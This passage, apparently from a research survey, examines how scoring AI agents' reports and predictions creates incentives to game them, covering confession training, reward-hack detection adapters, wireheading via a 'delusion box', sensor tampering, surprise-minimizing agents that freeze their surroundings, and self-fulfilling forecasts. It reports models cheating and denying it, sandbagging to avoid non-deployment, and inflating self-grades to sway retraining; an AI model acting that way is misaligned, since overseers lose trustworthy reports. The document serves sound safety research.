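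The gap of 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence. Africa and Ting measured a summary's quality by its overlap with a reference text, and even good summaries seldom score close to 1 on such measures. Training also used the task reward to adjust both the answer and the grade, even though the grade did not affect that reward.

### Hedging between a bet and a belief

People can use a stated belief as insurance against a bad result elsewhere. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which two players each choose A or B and each receive x if their choices match. Each player also guesses the other's choice and receives another x for a correct guess. Someone who chooses A and guesses B is certain to receive x, while someone who chooses A and guesses A receives either 2x or nothing. If a player's utility is the square root of the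 money received, the certain payment is better unless the chance that the other player will choose A is above about 0.71. A player who puts that chance at 0.6 will therefore guess B despite thinking A more likely.

The researchers ran nine versions of their experiments with 282 students in London and Copenhagen. They found no sign of hedging in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the opportunity to hedge was hard to see and worth little. In the matching game, a sizable share of players stated guesses that contradicted their own choices. Some others understood how to hedge but did not, because they expected their partners to hedge and chose accordingly. An opportunity to hedge can change how people play as well as what they report.

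Blanco and colleagues' remedy is to pay for either the game or the guess, chosen at random. The player never receives both payments, so a false guess cannot make up for a loss in the game. This reduced hedging, but a few players still chose one letter and guessed the other, explaining that they wanted to be sure of being right in one of the two tasks. Armantier and Treich later characterized the effects of hedging, and of a financial stake in the predicted event, for all proper scoring rules and all risk-averse agents.

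A reinforcement learning agent that maximizes its expected total reward has no reason to hedge, because the correlation between the two payments doesn't change the expected total. But a designer can accidentally create a reason by capping the total reward. If the cap in the matching game is x, choosing A and guessing A earns x only when the other player chooses A, while hedging by choosing A and guessing B earns x every time.

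### Separate rewards and confession training

A more thorough remedy is to reward the report separately and keep it from affecting the reward for the task. This makes k zero in the formula, so any positive λ makes an honest report best. It also prevents the deliberate errors described in the previous section, provided that the score for the report never reinforces the answer.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) applies this idea to reports about the model's own conduct. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write a second output called a confession after answering a user. A system message prompts the confession, which has three parts: the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, an analysis of whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model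 scores the confession for honesty, and this score affects only the training of the confession. If the model cheated in its answer and admits it, it keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets a further reward for the admission.

The researchers tested the model on tasks designed to make it cheat, disobey instructions, invent facts or scheme. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an error that the model had not noticed, which would make those confessions honest but inaccurate.

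In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge often accepted these labels. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the faulty answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

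A follow-up article, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains why the same judge could encourage cheating in one output and honesty in the other. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so the trick earns more on average. Falsely denying the trick might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that cheated on purpose can confess by pointing to the trick, which the judge can easily check. If the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, confessing earns more than denying.

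This argument works best for misbehaviour that is easy to demonstrate. If the judge accepted true confessions only 40% of the time, the model would get more reward by denying the misbehaviour. The experiment also does not show how much of the improvement came from the confession reward, because a trick may become easier for a model to describe as it learns to use that trick regularly. A fair comparison would need the same training without confessions.

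Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the untrained model already rarely accused itself falsely. When the model had misbehaved, its confessions mainly shifted from saying it was unsure to admitting that it had failed an objective. This makes the reports more useful, but the untrained model may not have been lying when it said it was unsure, so the change could reflect more careful checking rather than greater honesty.

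Confessions do not prevent misbehaviour. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used little computing power and data. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the confession form's questions honestly without revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about. In many of their tests, a monitor that read the model's reasoning detected more misbehaviour than a monitor that read its confession, although adding the confession helped in some cases.

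A small replication by Abhishu found that the confessions of Qwen3-8B also became more honest with training. This is weak evidence, because a program counted the words and rewarded the confessions accordingly, so there was no weak judge to fool. The model also used the false labels from the start, because the prompt asked it to write a word count after each sentence.

### Keeping the two rewards apart

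Asking for a separate report is not enough. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a prompt asked the model to record its conduct in the same output as its answer, with no training for honesty. The record repeated the account in the answer.

Leaving the report out of the reward does not ensure that it stays honest either. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. The model had already learned to admit when it failed. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In the most extreme case, ten runs restarted from the same saved midpoint, differing only in random sampling, ended with between 11% and 88% of failures admitted.

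Feng and colleagues conclude that small random differences can grow during training when the reward does little to constrain a behaviour. They also tested the effect of giving every word in a response the same credit, as this kind of training does. An admission of failure comes at the end of a wrong answer, so training that makes the wrong answer less likely also makes the admission less likely. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, shielding the words of the report from this effect raised the rate of admission by 19 percentage points on average. Shared credit can therefore affect how often a model admits failure, but larger tests did not show that shielding reliably makes the rate more consistent between runs. A penalty for drifting from the original model on failed problems worked better. It halved the spread between runs but also reduced the number of problems solved.

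They also note that rewarding admissions directly cannot bring back admissions that have disappeared from the model's responses altogether, because training can reinforce only what the model sometimes does.

Even with separate rewards, training one output can change the other if both come from the same network. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) trained models to say whether their previous answer was a lie. When questioned about hidden objectives, these models revealed them with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original models. But half of the first answers in the training examples were lies, and Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the method makes models give more wrong answers to similar questions.

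*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer. Training the adapter therefore cannot change the answer. The method was tested on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward system and to deny doing so. The model never admitted to this without the adapter, but with it flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a flaw and cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary copy of Llama, which had never learned about the flaws, caught only 46.1%. The adapter therefore seems to draw on what the model had learned, though the researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of several prompts.

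### When the report has consequences later

Even if the rewards are separated during training, people can still act on the report afterwards. If a model admits to cheating, its developers may retrain it or decide not to release it. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands this could inflate its grades to influence these decisions, even if the grades never enter its reward. For an agent that plans ahead and cares about what happens to it, k is therefore no longer zero, and the designer can't look up its value or subtract it.

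One of the tests that Barak and colleagues used has a stake of this kind. They told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After confession training, the model appeared to confess less often on this test. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases, in which it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it did so to stay below the threshold. An overseer would most need to know this motive, and it is unclear whether the model was hiding it.

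Developers can also undo the separation between the confession reward and the task reward by penalizing answers in which the model admits a fault. This is the simplest way to use a confession, but it gives the model a reason to hide its faults, because admitting them lowers its task reward. Developers can avoid this by using confessions to find and repair faulty tests without changing the reward for the answers that revealed them.

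The report can also affect later rewards if the agent reads it. Dietz and colleagues delete each review from the conversation so that it cannot influence the model's next answer. Deleting the report is not possible for an agent such as Agent-BRACE, whose acting network depends on the written beliefs. Its belief writer also earns a reward when the agent completes the task, so it could earn more by overstating its certainty if, for example, the acting network were too cautious.

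*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, an untested proposal, deliberately links the reward for reporting to the reward for the task. It suggests letting a model report that a test is open to cheating and rewarding a correct report more than passing the test, perhaps with 110% of the normal reward. The model would then gain more by reporting a loophole than by using it, whereas confession training lets it keep the reward it got by cheating. The higher reward for reporting would also give the model an incentive to make false reports, so it would have to prove its claim by submitting two nearly identical wrong answers, one of which passes only because it uses the loophole. Developers would also include tests they believe are secure, to catch models that report everything.

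## Acting to make the world easier to predict

An agent that can act may raise its score without misreporting, by changing the state it reports on. Suppose the two-door room has a lever that puts the object behind the left door, wherever it was before. An agent that listens once and reports honestly has an expected Brier score of −0.1275. An agent that pulls the lever without listening, and reports that the object is certainly on the left, scores 0, the highest possible score. Its report is honest and correct, but the agent has learned nothing about where the object was before.

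The incentive exists because G, the expected score of an honest report, is convex. Listening and pulling the lever both move the belief towards the ends of the curve, where G is high. Evidence cannot change the average belief. Before listening, the agent expects to end up at 0.85 half the time and at 0.15 half the time, which average to the original 0.5. It gains only because G is higher on average at those two beliefs than at 0.5. Pulling the lever changes the average itself, from 0.5 to 1. A strictly convex curve is always highest at one of its ends, so under any strictly proper rule, an agent that can set the probability does best to set it to 0 or 1.

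The designer can influence which outcome the agent prefers. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that an in-house prediction market on whether a product will be released may encourage sabotage. If the chance of release is 0.5, an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.25, but one who wrecks the product and predicts that it won't be released scores 0. Adding a bonus of 1 for success, as in RLCR, raises the expected score of an honest report to p², where p is now the chance of release. Sabotage then lowers the expected score from 0.25 to 0. Shi and colleagues characterize all the proper scoring rules that never reward undesirable actions, and show that such mechanisms can overpay. Here, every forecaster collects the bonus if the product is released, including those who did nothing to bring that about. The designer also has to know which outcome is better. Neither is better in the two-door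 room, where a bonus that discourages the agent from making sure the object is on the left gives it more reason to make sure the object is on the right.

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier loss does not always reveal that the agent used the lever. If the agent always moves the object to the left, uncertainty and resolution are both zero, which shows that the rounds were trivial to predict. But if the lever works in both directions and the agent uses each half the time, uncertainty and resolution are both 0.25. An agent that perfectly located an object whose position it had not influenced would get the same figures if the object were on each side half the time.

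### Familiar states and frozen surroundings

Some researchers reward predictability on purpose. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents with the reward log p(s), where s is the new state and p is a distribution fitted to the states the agent has already visited in that episode. This reward is the log score of a simple forecast that the next state will resemble the earlier ones. The agent can't improve the forecasting method, so it can only increase its reward by acting to make the forecast come true.

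In Tetris, where blocks pile up unless the player clears them, this agent learned to play almost perfectly without receiving the game's own reward. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. Compared with random play, the agent lowered the entropy of the states it visited by 11.9 in Tetris and by 43.1 in one Doom level. An agent rewarded for novelty raised entropy by only 1.5 in Tetris and lowered it by only 0.3 in the Doom level. Berseth and colleagues chose games in which disorder grows unless the player acts, and they note that in a static environment the agent may find a trivial way to keep entropy low.

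*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an agent rewarded for minimizing surprise acted to make its surroundings easier to predict. It stood still in a maze and scored zero in the Atari game Freeway, but on a map full of moving butterflies it caught them, because a caught butterfly no longer moves. An agent rewarded for maximizing surprise solved the maze but avoided the butterflies.

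Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses whichever of the two rewards lets it change the entropy more, compared with random play. On a large map, it caught more than half the butterflies. When the butterflies were so dense that even a random agent caught many, it learned to avoid them because that changed the entropy more. How much an agent controls its surroundings is therefore a poor guide to whether it is doing what a designer would want.

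These agents saw the whole map. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, studied agents that see only a small area and have to maintain a belief about the rest. One of their environments has an empty room and a busy room in which particles move around. The agent can "tag" a particle, which stops it permanently. After that, the agent knows where the particle is without looking. The researchers compared several rewards, testing each in 150 runs per environment:

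- With Berseth and colleagues' reward applied to what the agent saw, the agent often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.
- With a reward for information gained from each observation, the agent found the particles and watched them, but did not stop them.
- With the researchers' main reward, which favours beliefs that stay close to the agent's earlier beliefs, the agent sought out the particles and stopped them.

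In a three-dimensional room with a bouncing box, the agent with the main reward usually froze the box. Freezing it also earned a high reward for certainty. If the agent's model is correct, that reward equals the expected log score, so the log score would also reward freezing the box.

Rhinehart and colleagues regard this control as a useful skill for an agent to learn before it has a task. But they warn that an agent deployed among living things without safeguards may learn to trap or destroy them, and that several such robots would probably try to disable one another. An agent that only reports can still affect the world through people who follow its advice. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson points out that rewarding such an agent for accuracy gives it an incentive to steer those people towards more predictable actions.

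### The dark room

Critics of the free energy principle raised the same problem earlier. The principle, which is the theory behind active inference, holds that organisms act to minimize surprise. Nothing surprising happens in a dark, empty room, so an organism that followed the principle should enter one and stay there. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends this objection to AI agents that maximize an internal reward, since such an agent could likewise enter any state that reliably gives a high reward and stay there.

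One reply is that evolution favoured humans who left such rooms. The 2026 paper leaves open whether this is correct. Even if it is, the reply explains leaving by its survival value, and an artificial agent trained only to avoid surprise has no such evolutionary history.

Berseth and colleagues reply instead that real environments rarely stay predictable on their own. A robot rewarded for predictable surroundings may have to build a shelter from the weather, and will meet unfamiliar states while building it. In one test, enemies chased the agent through a house with a safe room, and the doors to that room changed position every time. The agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on for less later. It needed an extra reward for exploration to discover the room. This shows that minimizing surprise can require skill and planning, but the agent was still heading for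 a quiet room, and nothing in its reward would make it leave.

A third reply is that active inference also includes curiosity. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, summarizes the argument, made in response to Sun and Firestone's criticism of the principle, that the exploratory part of expected free energy is enough to drive an agent out of the room. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that faces this problem because it prefers transitions its model predicts with certainty. The paper's solution is to adjust a parameter so that the agent instead chooses actions likely to improve its model.

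This works by giving the agent another goal, which implies that minimizing surprise is not enough. The new goal may also stop motivating the agent. In an environment with fixed rules, an agent that has learned all of them gains nothing more by exploring, and only its other preferences can keep it out of the dark room.

### The delusion box

An agent can also leave the world alone and change what it observes. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with a device they call the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent's senses. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but at every step the agent can program it to replace the true observation with any other. They consider four idealized agents. Each starts with a probability for every environment that a computer program could produce, rules out those that contradict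 its observations, and plans perfectly.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Its reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal, judged by its observations | Produces observations in which it has achieved the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Number of correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence it can easily predict |
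| Knowledge-seeking | Amount it can rule out about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent does not need to be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it could earn without using one. Using the box is worth at least P, while not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds when r̄ is 0.5. The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, a probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

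The prediction-seeking agent is closest to one rewarded for accurate beliefs. It gets 1 for each correct prediction and 0 otherwise, which is the best-guess score added up over time. Ring and Orseau argue that it will make fewer mistakes learning that it has a box than learning how the complicated world behind the box works. Once it considers the box likely enough, it programs the box to produce a simple sequence and predicts that sequence forever. This blinds the agent because it has to replace its observations, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can change its reward signal and still see everything else.

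The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make its history of observations as improbable as possible under the probabilities it started with. When each environment fully determines what the agent will see, few environments could have produced an improbable history, so an agent with such a history has ruled out nearly all the others. A sequence from the box carries no information about the world behind it, so it cannot rule out any version of that world. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this agent behaves as designed. They argue this for a version that already knows its environment when it plans, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that their arguments about the other three agents are not complete proofs.

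Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. The prediction-seeking agent then has a reason to observe the world outside the delusion box, because a change to its program could end its easy predictions. But it cannot predict that world perfectly, so watching for threats lowers its score.

An agent can exploit a belief score whenever it can tamper with the sensor that supplies the "truth". If a camera records which door an object is behind, the agent can cover the lens with a picture of the object on the left, predict "left" with certainty, and get a perfect Brier score of 0. Reading the true state from a simulator's memory prevents this, as long as the agent cannot alter that memory, but the agent can still move the object.

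### Attraction to noise

Rewarding surprise instead of predictability leads to the opposite failure, in which the agent seeks out what it can't predict. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors so that it would explore what it did not yet understand, but random events keep producing errors however much the agent learns. Suppose the two-door room also has a screen that randomly shows "left" or "right" each time the agent looks. An agent rewarded with its own Brier loss would get an average of 0.25 per look, however long it watched, while its reward for predicting the object's position would shrink with every sound. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

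Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has the same flaw in a random world. Each toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the agent's history, so watching 100 tosses makes that history about 10³⁰ times less probable while teaching the agent nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore distinguishes this entropy-seeking agent, which Orseau introduced in 2011, from an information-seeking agent that Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2013. The information-seeking agent maximizes the expected change in its beliefs about the environment. The two agents are equivalent in deterministic environments, but in random ones noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, shows the difference in a grid with a source of noise next to the starting square. The entropy-seeking agents watched the noise and stopped exploring, while the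 information-seeking agent ignored it.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) placed a neural network agent in a maze with a television, let it change the channel at random, and found that this could harm exploration. One attempted solution was to reward the agent for prediction error only on features it can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails when the agent can change the channel, because its own actions then produce the noise.

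An agent's success at its task may not show how distracted it is. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a noisy television reduced the success of an agent with a popular novelty reward by about 11%, compared with 8% for a different kind of agent. But the novelty-seeking agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, even after it had found its goal.

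*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured what this does to a world model. The agent explored a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid kept the same pattern, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the random side and explored for 35,000 steps while a network learned to predict the patterns. The table shows the network's average error on the fixed patterns over five runs.

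| Reward for exploring | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells it has rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Fall in prediction error after one training step | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error above a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Prediction error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

A network that gave every pixel a probability of 0.5 would have an error of 7.07, so the network of the agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the fixed patterns. That agent had moved entirely to the random half within the first few thousand steps. The agent with the learned noise level spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for an agent that moved at random.

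### What the remedies give up

A good remedy removes the reward for making the world predictable without adding a reward for making it unpredictable. The next table compares four ways of scoring an agent that starts with a belief of 0.5 in the two-door room. All figures are averages. The lever does not reveal where the object was. "Shuffles" means the agent moves the object behind a random door without seeing which one.

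| What the agent does | Brier score, current state | Fall in entropy | Information from observations | Brier score, starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens once | −0.1275 | 0.270 | 0.270 | −0.1275 |
| Listens twice | −0.0856 | 0.415 | 0.415 | −0.0856 |
| Pulls the lever | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.2500 |
| Listens, shuffles, listens again | −0.1275 | 0.270 | 0.541 | −0.1275 |

The middle columns show two versions of information gain, which agree if the agent only listens, but not if it can move the object. One, the fall in entropy, counts any increase in certainty, so it rewards pulling the lever most. The other, which Rhinehart and colleagues used, compares the belief after each observation with what the agent predicted just before it. Pulling the lever earns no reward under this version, because the agent already knew what the lever would do. But the agent can create new uncertainty without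 penalty and get a reward for resolving it, so shuffling earns more reward than listening twice. Rhinehart and colleagues note that such an agent may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands. When they combined this reward with one for stable beliefs, the agent often pinned the bouncing box against a wall without freezing it, perhaps because the remaining movement still provided some information.

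A reward for information also leaves out the designer's other goals. In Doom, Rhinehart and colleagues' information-seeking agent kept its view centred on a nearby monster instead of shooting it. *Model-based Utility Functions* similarly objects that knowledge-seeking agents' aims are too specialized to solve the delusion problem for AI agents in general.

Scoring improvement over a baseline works only if the baseline accounts for the agent's actions. Compared with a forecaster who always reports 0.5, listening once improves the Brier score by 0.1225 and pulling the lever improves it by 0.25. A better baseline is the forecast of someone who knows what the agent did but not what it observed. That person knows where the lever put the object, so pulling the lever earns nothing, while listening still earns 0.1225. If the agent is scored after every sound, shuffling between two sounds reduces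 its total from 0.287 to 0.245. But the agent can still gain by making a predictable object unpredictable. If the object is known to start on the left, listening alone earns nothing, but shuffling and then listening earns 0.1225.

In a complicated environment, the designer has to estimate the baseline. Bhaskara and Wang trained a second network to predict how much error would remain at each cell after training. For the random cells, its estimate came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400, long before the main network had learned the patterns. The estimate also includes errors that remain because the main network is too small or too poorly trained, so the agent is not rewarded for studying things that a better network could learn. Bhaskara and Wang see this as an efficient use of a limited network, but it could leave permanent gaps in the world model. They have tested the method only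 in this grid. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which rewards learning progress in a different way, calls reliable exploration around noise an open problem.

Asking fixed questions about states that the agent did not choose avoids both incentives. In the last column, neither the lever nor shuffling helps, because the agent can't change where the object was at the start. More generally, the designer can choose a set of situations in advance and ask about all of them, wherever the agent has been. Bhaskara and Wang evaluated their networks this way, testing them on all 450 cells with fixed patterns. However, the designer needs to know the right answer to every question, which is often possible only in a simulator. The agent also puts effort into situations it may never meet, and gets no credit for keeping track of changes that nobody asks about.

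The designer can also train the predictor and the actor separately, the predictor only on a proper score for its reports and the actor only on the reward for the task. The actor then gains nothing by pulling the lever to improve the reports. Agent-BRACE likewise does not train its acting network on the belief rewards. VAGEN uses one network for both jobs, so a reward for a correct description also reinforces actions that lead to easily described states, although the task reward may work against this.

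Using separate networks for prediction and action does not by itself stop an agent from acting to make the world easier to predict. Rhinehart and colleagues trained their belief model and their acting policy separately, but the policy's reward depended on the model's beliefs, so it still learned to freeze the particles. If the designer removes that dependence, the actor also loses its incentive to gather evidence that would improve only the reports. In the two-door room, an actor that is penalized for each sound and has no use for the object would never listen, and the predictor could do no better than report 0.5.

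A partial solution is to add a second actor that only collects training data. Rhinehart and colleagues rewarded such a policy for visiting places where several versions of the belief model disagreed. Its observations helped to train the belief model, but not the policy that controlled the particles. This can improve the predictor's world model, but it doesn't provide the evidence needed to report on the particular room the first actor is in.

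## Reports that change the outcome they predict

An agent that can't affect an outcome directly can still change it if people act on the agent's report. Hudson gives the example of inflation forecasts, which affect how people spend and therefore affect inflation. Researchers call a prediction that influences its own outcome performative. Proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty for such predictions, because the probability of the event depends on what the agent reports.

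Let f(r) be the probability of the event after the agent has reported r. The agent knows f, but the designer does not. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a report a fixed point if f(r) = r, meaning that it still matches the agent's belief after the agent has made it. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty because people can rely on such a report even though it has affected them. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists. If, in addition, any change in the report changes the probability by at most a fixed fraction (below 1) of that change, there is exactly one fixed point.

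### A best report that is not a fixed point

Suppose an agent forecasts whether a concert will sell out, and fans read the forecast. If it reports 0.7, the probability is 0.7. Each further 0.1 in the report persuades a few more fans to buy early and raises the probability by 0.025. The only fixed point is therefore 0.7. The expected Brier score of a report r is

−(r − f(r))² − f(r)(1 − f(r)).

Reporting 0.7 gives a score of −0.210. Reporting 0.8 raises the probability of a sell-out to 0.725, so the report is wrong by 0.075. This error lowers the score by about 0.006, but the sell-out is also easier to predict, which raises the score by about 0.011. The resulting score of −0.205 is the best the agent can get, so the scoring rule rewards a report that the agent knows is false.

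The table shows how the best report changes with the influence, which is the change in the probability divided by the change in the report. The fixed point is 0.7 in every row.

| Influence | Best report | Resulting probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.7000 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.725 | 0.7025 | 0.0225 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.7250 | 0.0750 |
| 0.40 | 1.000 | 0.8200 | 0.1800 |
| 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.9700 | 0.0300 |

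The error is largest at moderate influence. When influence is very strong, almost any report comes close to making itself true.

A short derivation covers other proper rules. The expected score is the height, at f(r), of the line that touches G at r, which is G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r). Setting the slope of this expression to zero shows that a best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r) ÷ G″(r).

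Here f′ is the influence, G′ is the agent's gain from making the event more likely, and G″ measures how heavily the rule penalizes inaccuracy. A fixed point can be the best report only if the influence or G′ is zero there. Under the Brier score, G′ is zero only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of outcomes. If the influence is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, a fixed point that gives every outcome a nonzero probability has zero chance of being the best report.

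The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. It is at most half the influence under the Brier score and at most about 0.22 times the influence under the log score.

To estimate the typical size of errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated random worlds with five outcomes and scored reports with the Brier score. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the resulting ones, so moving 0.05 of probability from one outcome to another counts as about 0.07. Over the 948 worlds in which the calculation finished, the average error was 0.100 and the median was 0.076. They conclude that errors above 5–10% are common. However, reports strongly affected the outcomes in these worlds. The published figures imply that the influence in its strongest direction averaged about 0.56. A forecaster with few readers would have less reason to misreport.

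### Two fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. In a simplified version, readers withdraw their money if the reported probability is 0.5 or more. The probability of a run is 0.9 if they do and 0.2 if they don't. Both 0.2 and 0.9 are fixed points, so the agent can be honest and accurate either way. Its expected Brier score is −0.16 for reporting 0.2 and −0.09 for reporting 0.9, so it scores better by making a run more likely, and checking only the accuracy of its reports would not reveal a problem.

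The more extreme fixed point scores higher because G is convex, and for the same reason a fixed point between two others never has the highest score. Honesty therefore does not determine which outcome the agent will bring about, and Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such an agent only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable.

### How much a better rule can help

A designer can make the error as small as desired if there are two outcomes and the influence has a known limit. To do this, the designer chooses a G whose curvature is large compared with its slope everywhere. For example, if G(p) = e^(Kp), then G′ ÷ G″ is 1/K, so the error is the influence divided by K. In the concert example, K = 25 limits the error to 0.01. The best report is about 0.713, and the resulting probability is about 0.703.

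However, the penalties become very uneven. With K = 25, misreporting by a given amount is penalized about 485 million times as heavily at a belief of 0.9 as at a belief of 0.1. An agent trained with this rule might learn almost nothing about low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. This rule also still favours the fixed point with the highest probability, so it would encourage the bank run. Its mirror image, e^(−Kp), favours the lowest, but the designer must know which outcome is better before choosing between them.

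With more than two outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every world with a given limit on influence, because the agent can misreport in one direction and shift the true probabilities in another. Reports that would have equal expected scores if they were honest form a curve, like a contour line on a map. In the world constructed for the proof, sliding the report along this curve moves the true probabilities towards values that are easier to predict. Every convex G has a stretch of contour straight enough for the agent to gain more from this shift than it loses through inaccuracy. The error proved unavoidable is only about 1.3% of the influence when the influence is weak. Perfect accuracy is therefore impossible to guarantee in general, but some rules may still be accurate enough for many purposes.

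### Training that settles at a fixed point

An agent that plans for the best score will exploit its influence on the outcome, but some training processes do not. A report is performatively stable if, given the outcomes it produces, no other report would score better. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

Repeated retraining can lead an agent to a report that matches the outcome frequency it produces. Suppose the concert agent starts by reporting a 0.8 chance of a sellout. Concerts then sell out 72.5% of the time, so a developer who retrains the agent on these results gets one that reports 0.725. The next round gives about 0.706, and further rounds bring the report closer to 0.7. Training that adjusts the report by the slope of its score on each observed outcome also stops at 0.7, because the slope is calculated as if the report had no effect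 on the outcome.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, policy-gradient methods such as GRPO reinforce any report that scored higher, even if it did so by changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that these methods therefore lead to the best-scoring report, which is 0.8 in this example. A developer can bring back the same incentive by accident, for example by trying many training set-ups and keeping the one whose agent received the highest total score.

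Stable training doesn't favor any fixed point over another, but it may end at a bad one. In the bank example, an agent that starts at 0.3 settles at 0.2, while one that starts at 0.6 settles at 0.9. Training may also never settle. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers extra care, which lowers the chance to 20%, but a forecast of 20% doesn't, so the chance returns to 90% and no fixed point exists. An agent that plans for the best Brier score would report exactly 70%, the most accurate forecast that doesn't trigger extra care, and 90% of these patients would die.

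A trained agent's behavior after deployment is less certain. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only on historical data may never learn to consider the effects of its reports. Hudson warns that it might generalize differently and start to exploit those effects once it knows that people read its forecasts. The training data fit both kinds of agent equally well, because historical outcomes never depended on the agent's reports.

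### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads, so that the rewarded answers cannot influence the outcome. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The operators of their "counterfactual oracle" usually end its episode without a reward and then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, they hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the answer with a proper scoring rule. The oracle's best answer is therefore what it expects to happen if nobody reads it.

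In the hospital example, an agent predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast reports a 90% chance of death, because the patient would get no extra care. The forecast is wrong for patients who then receive the care, but the hospital can use it to identify who needs that care.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. A prediction of 10.5 for the same company was a fixed point, meaning it would have come true when read, but training did not push the network toward it. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for those people read.

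The method has several costs:

- The agent learns only from hidden answers. If the hospital hides one forecast in 100, it needs about 100,000 patients to score 1,000 forecasts, and it must treat those 1,000 patients without the forecast's help.
- A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment in the hidden cases too.
- The operators must not put the same question to a second oracle when they hide the first one's answer. The first oracle might expect this and predict the effects of the second answer.
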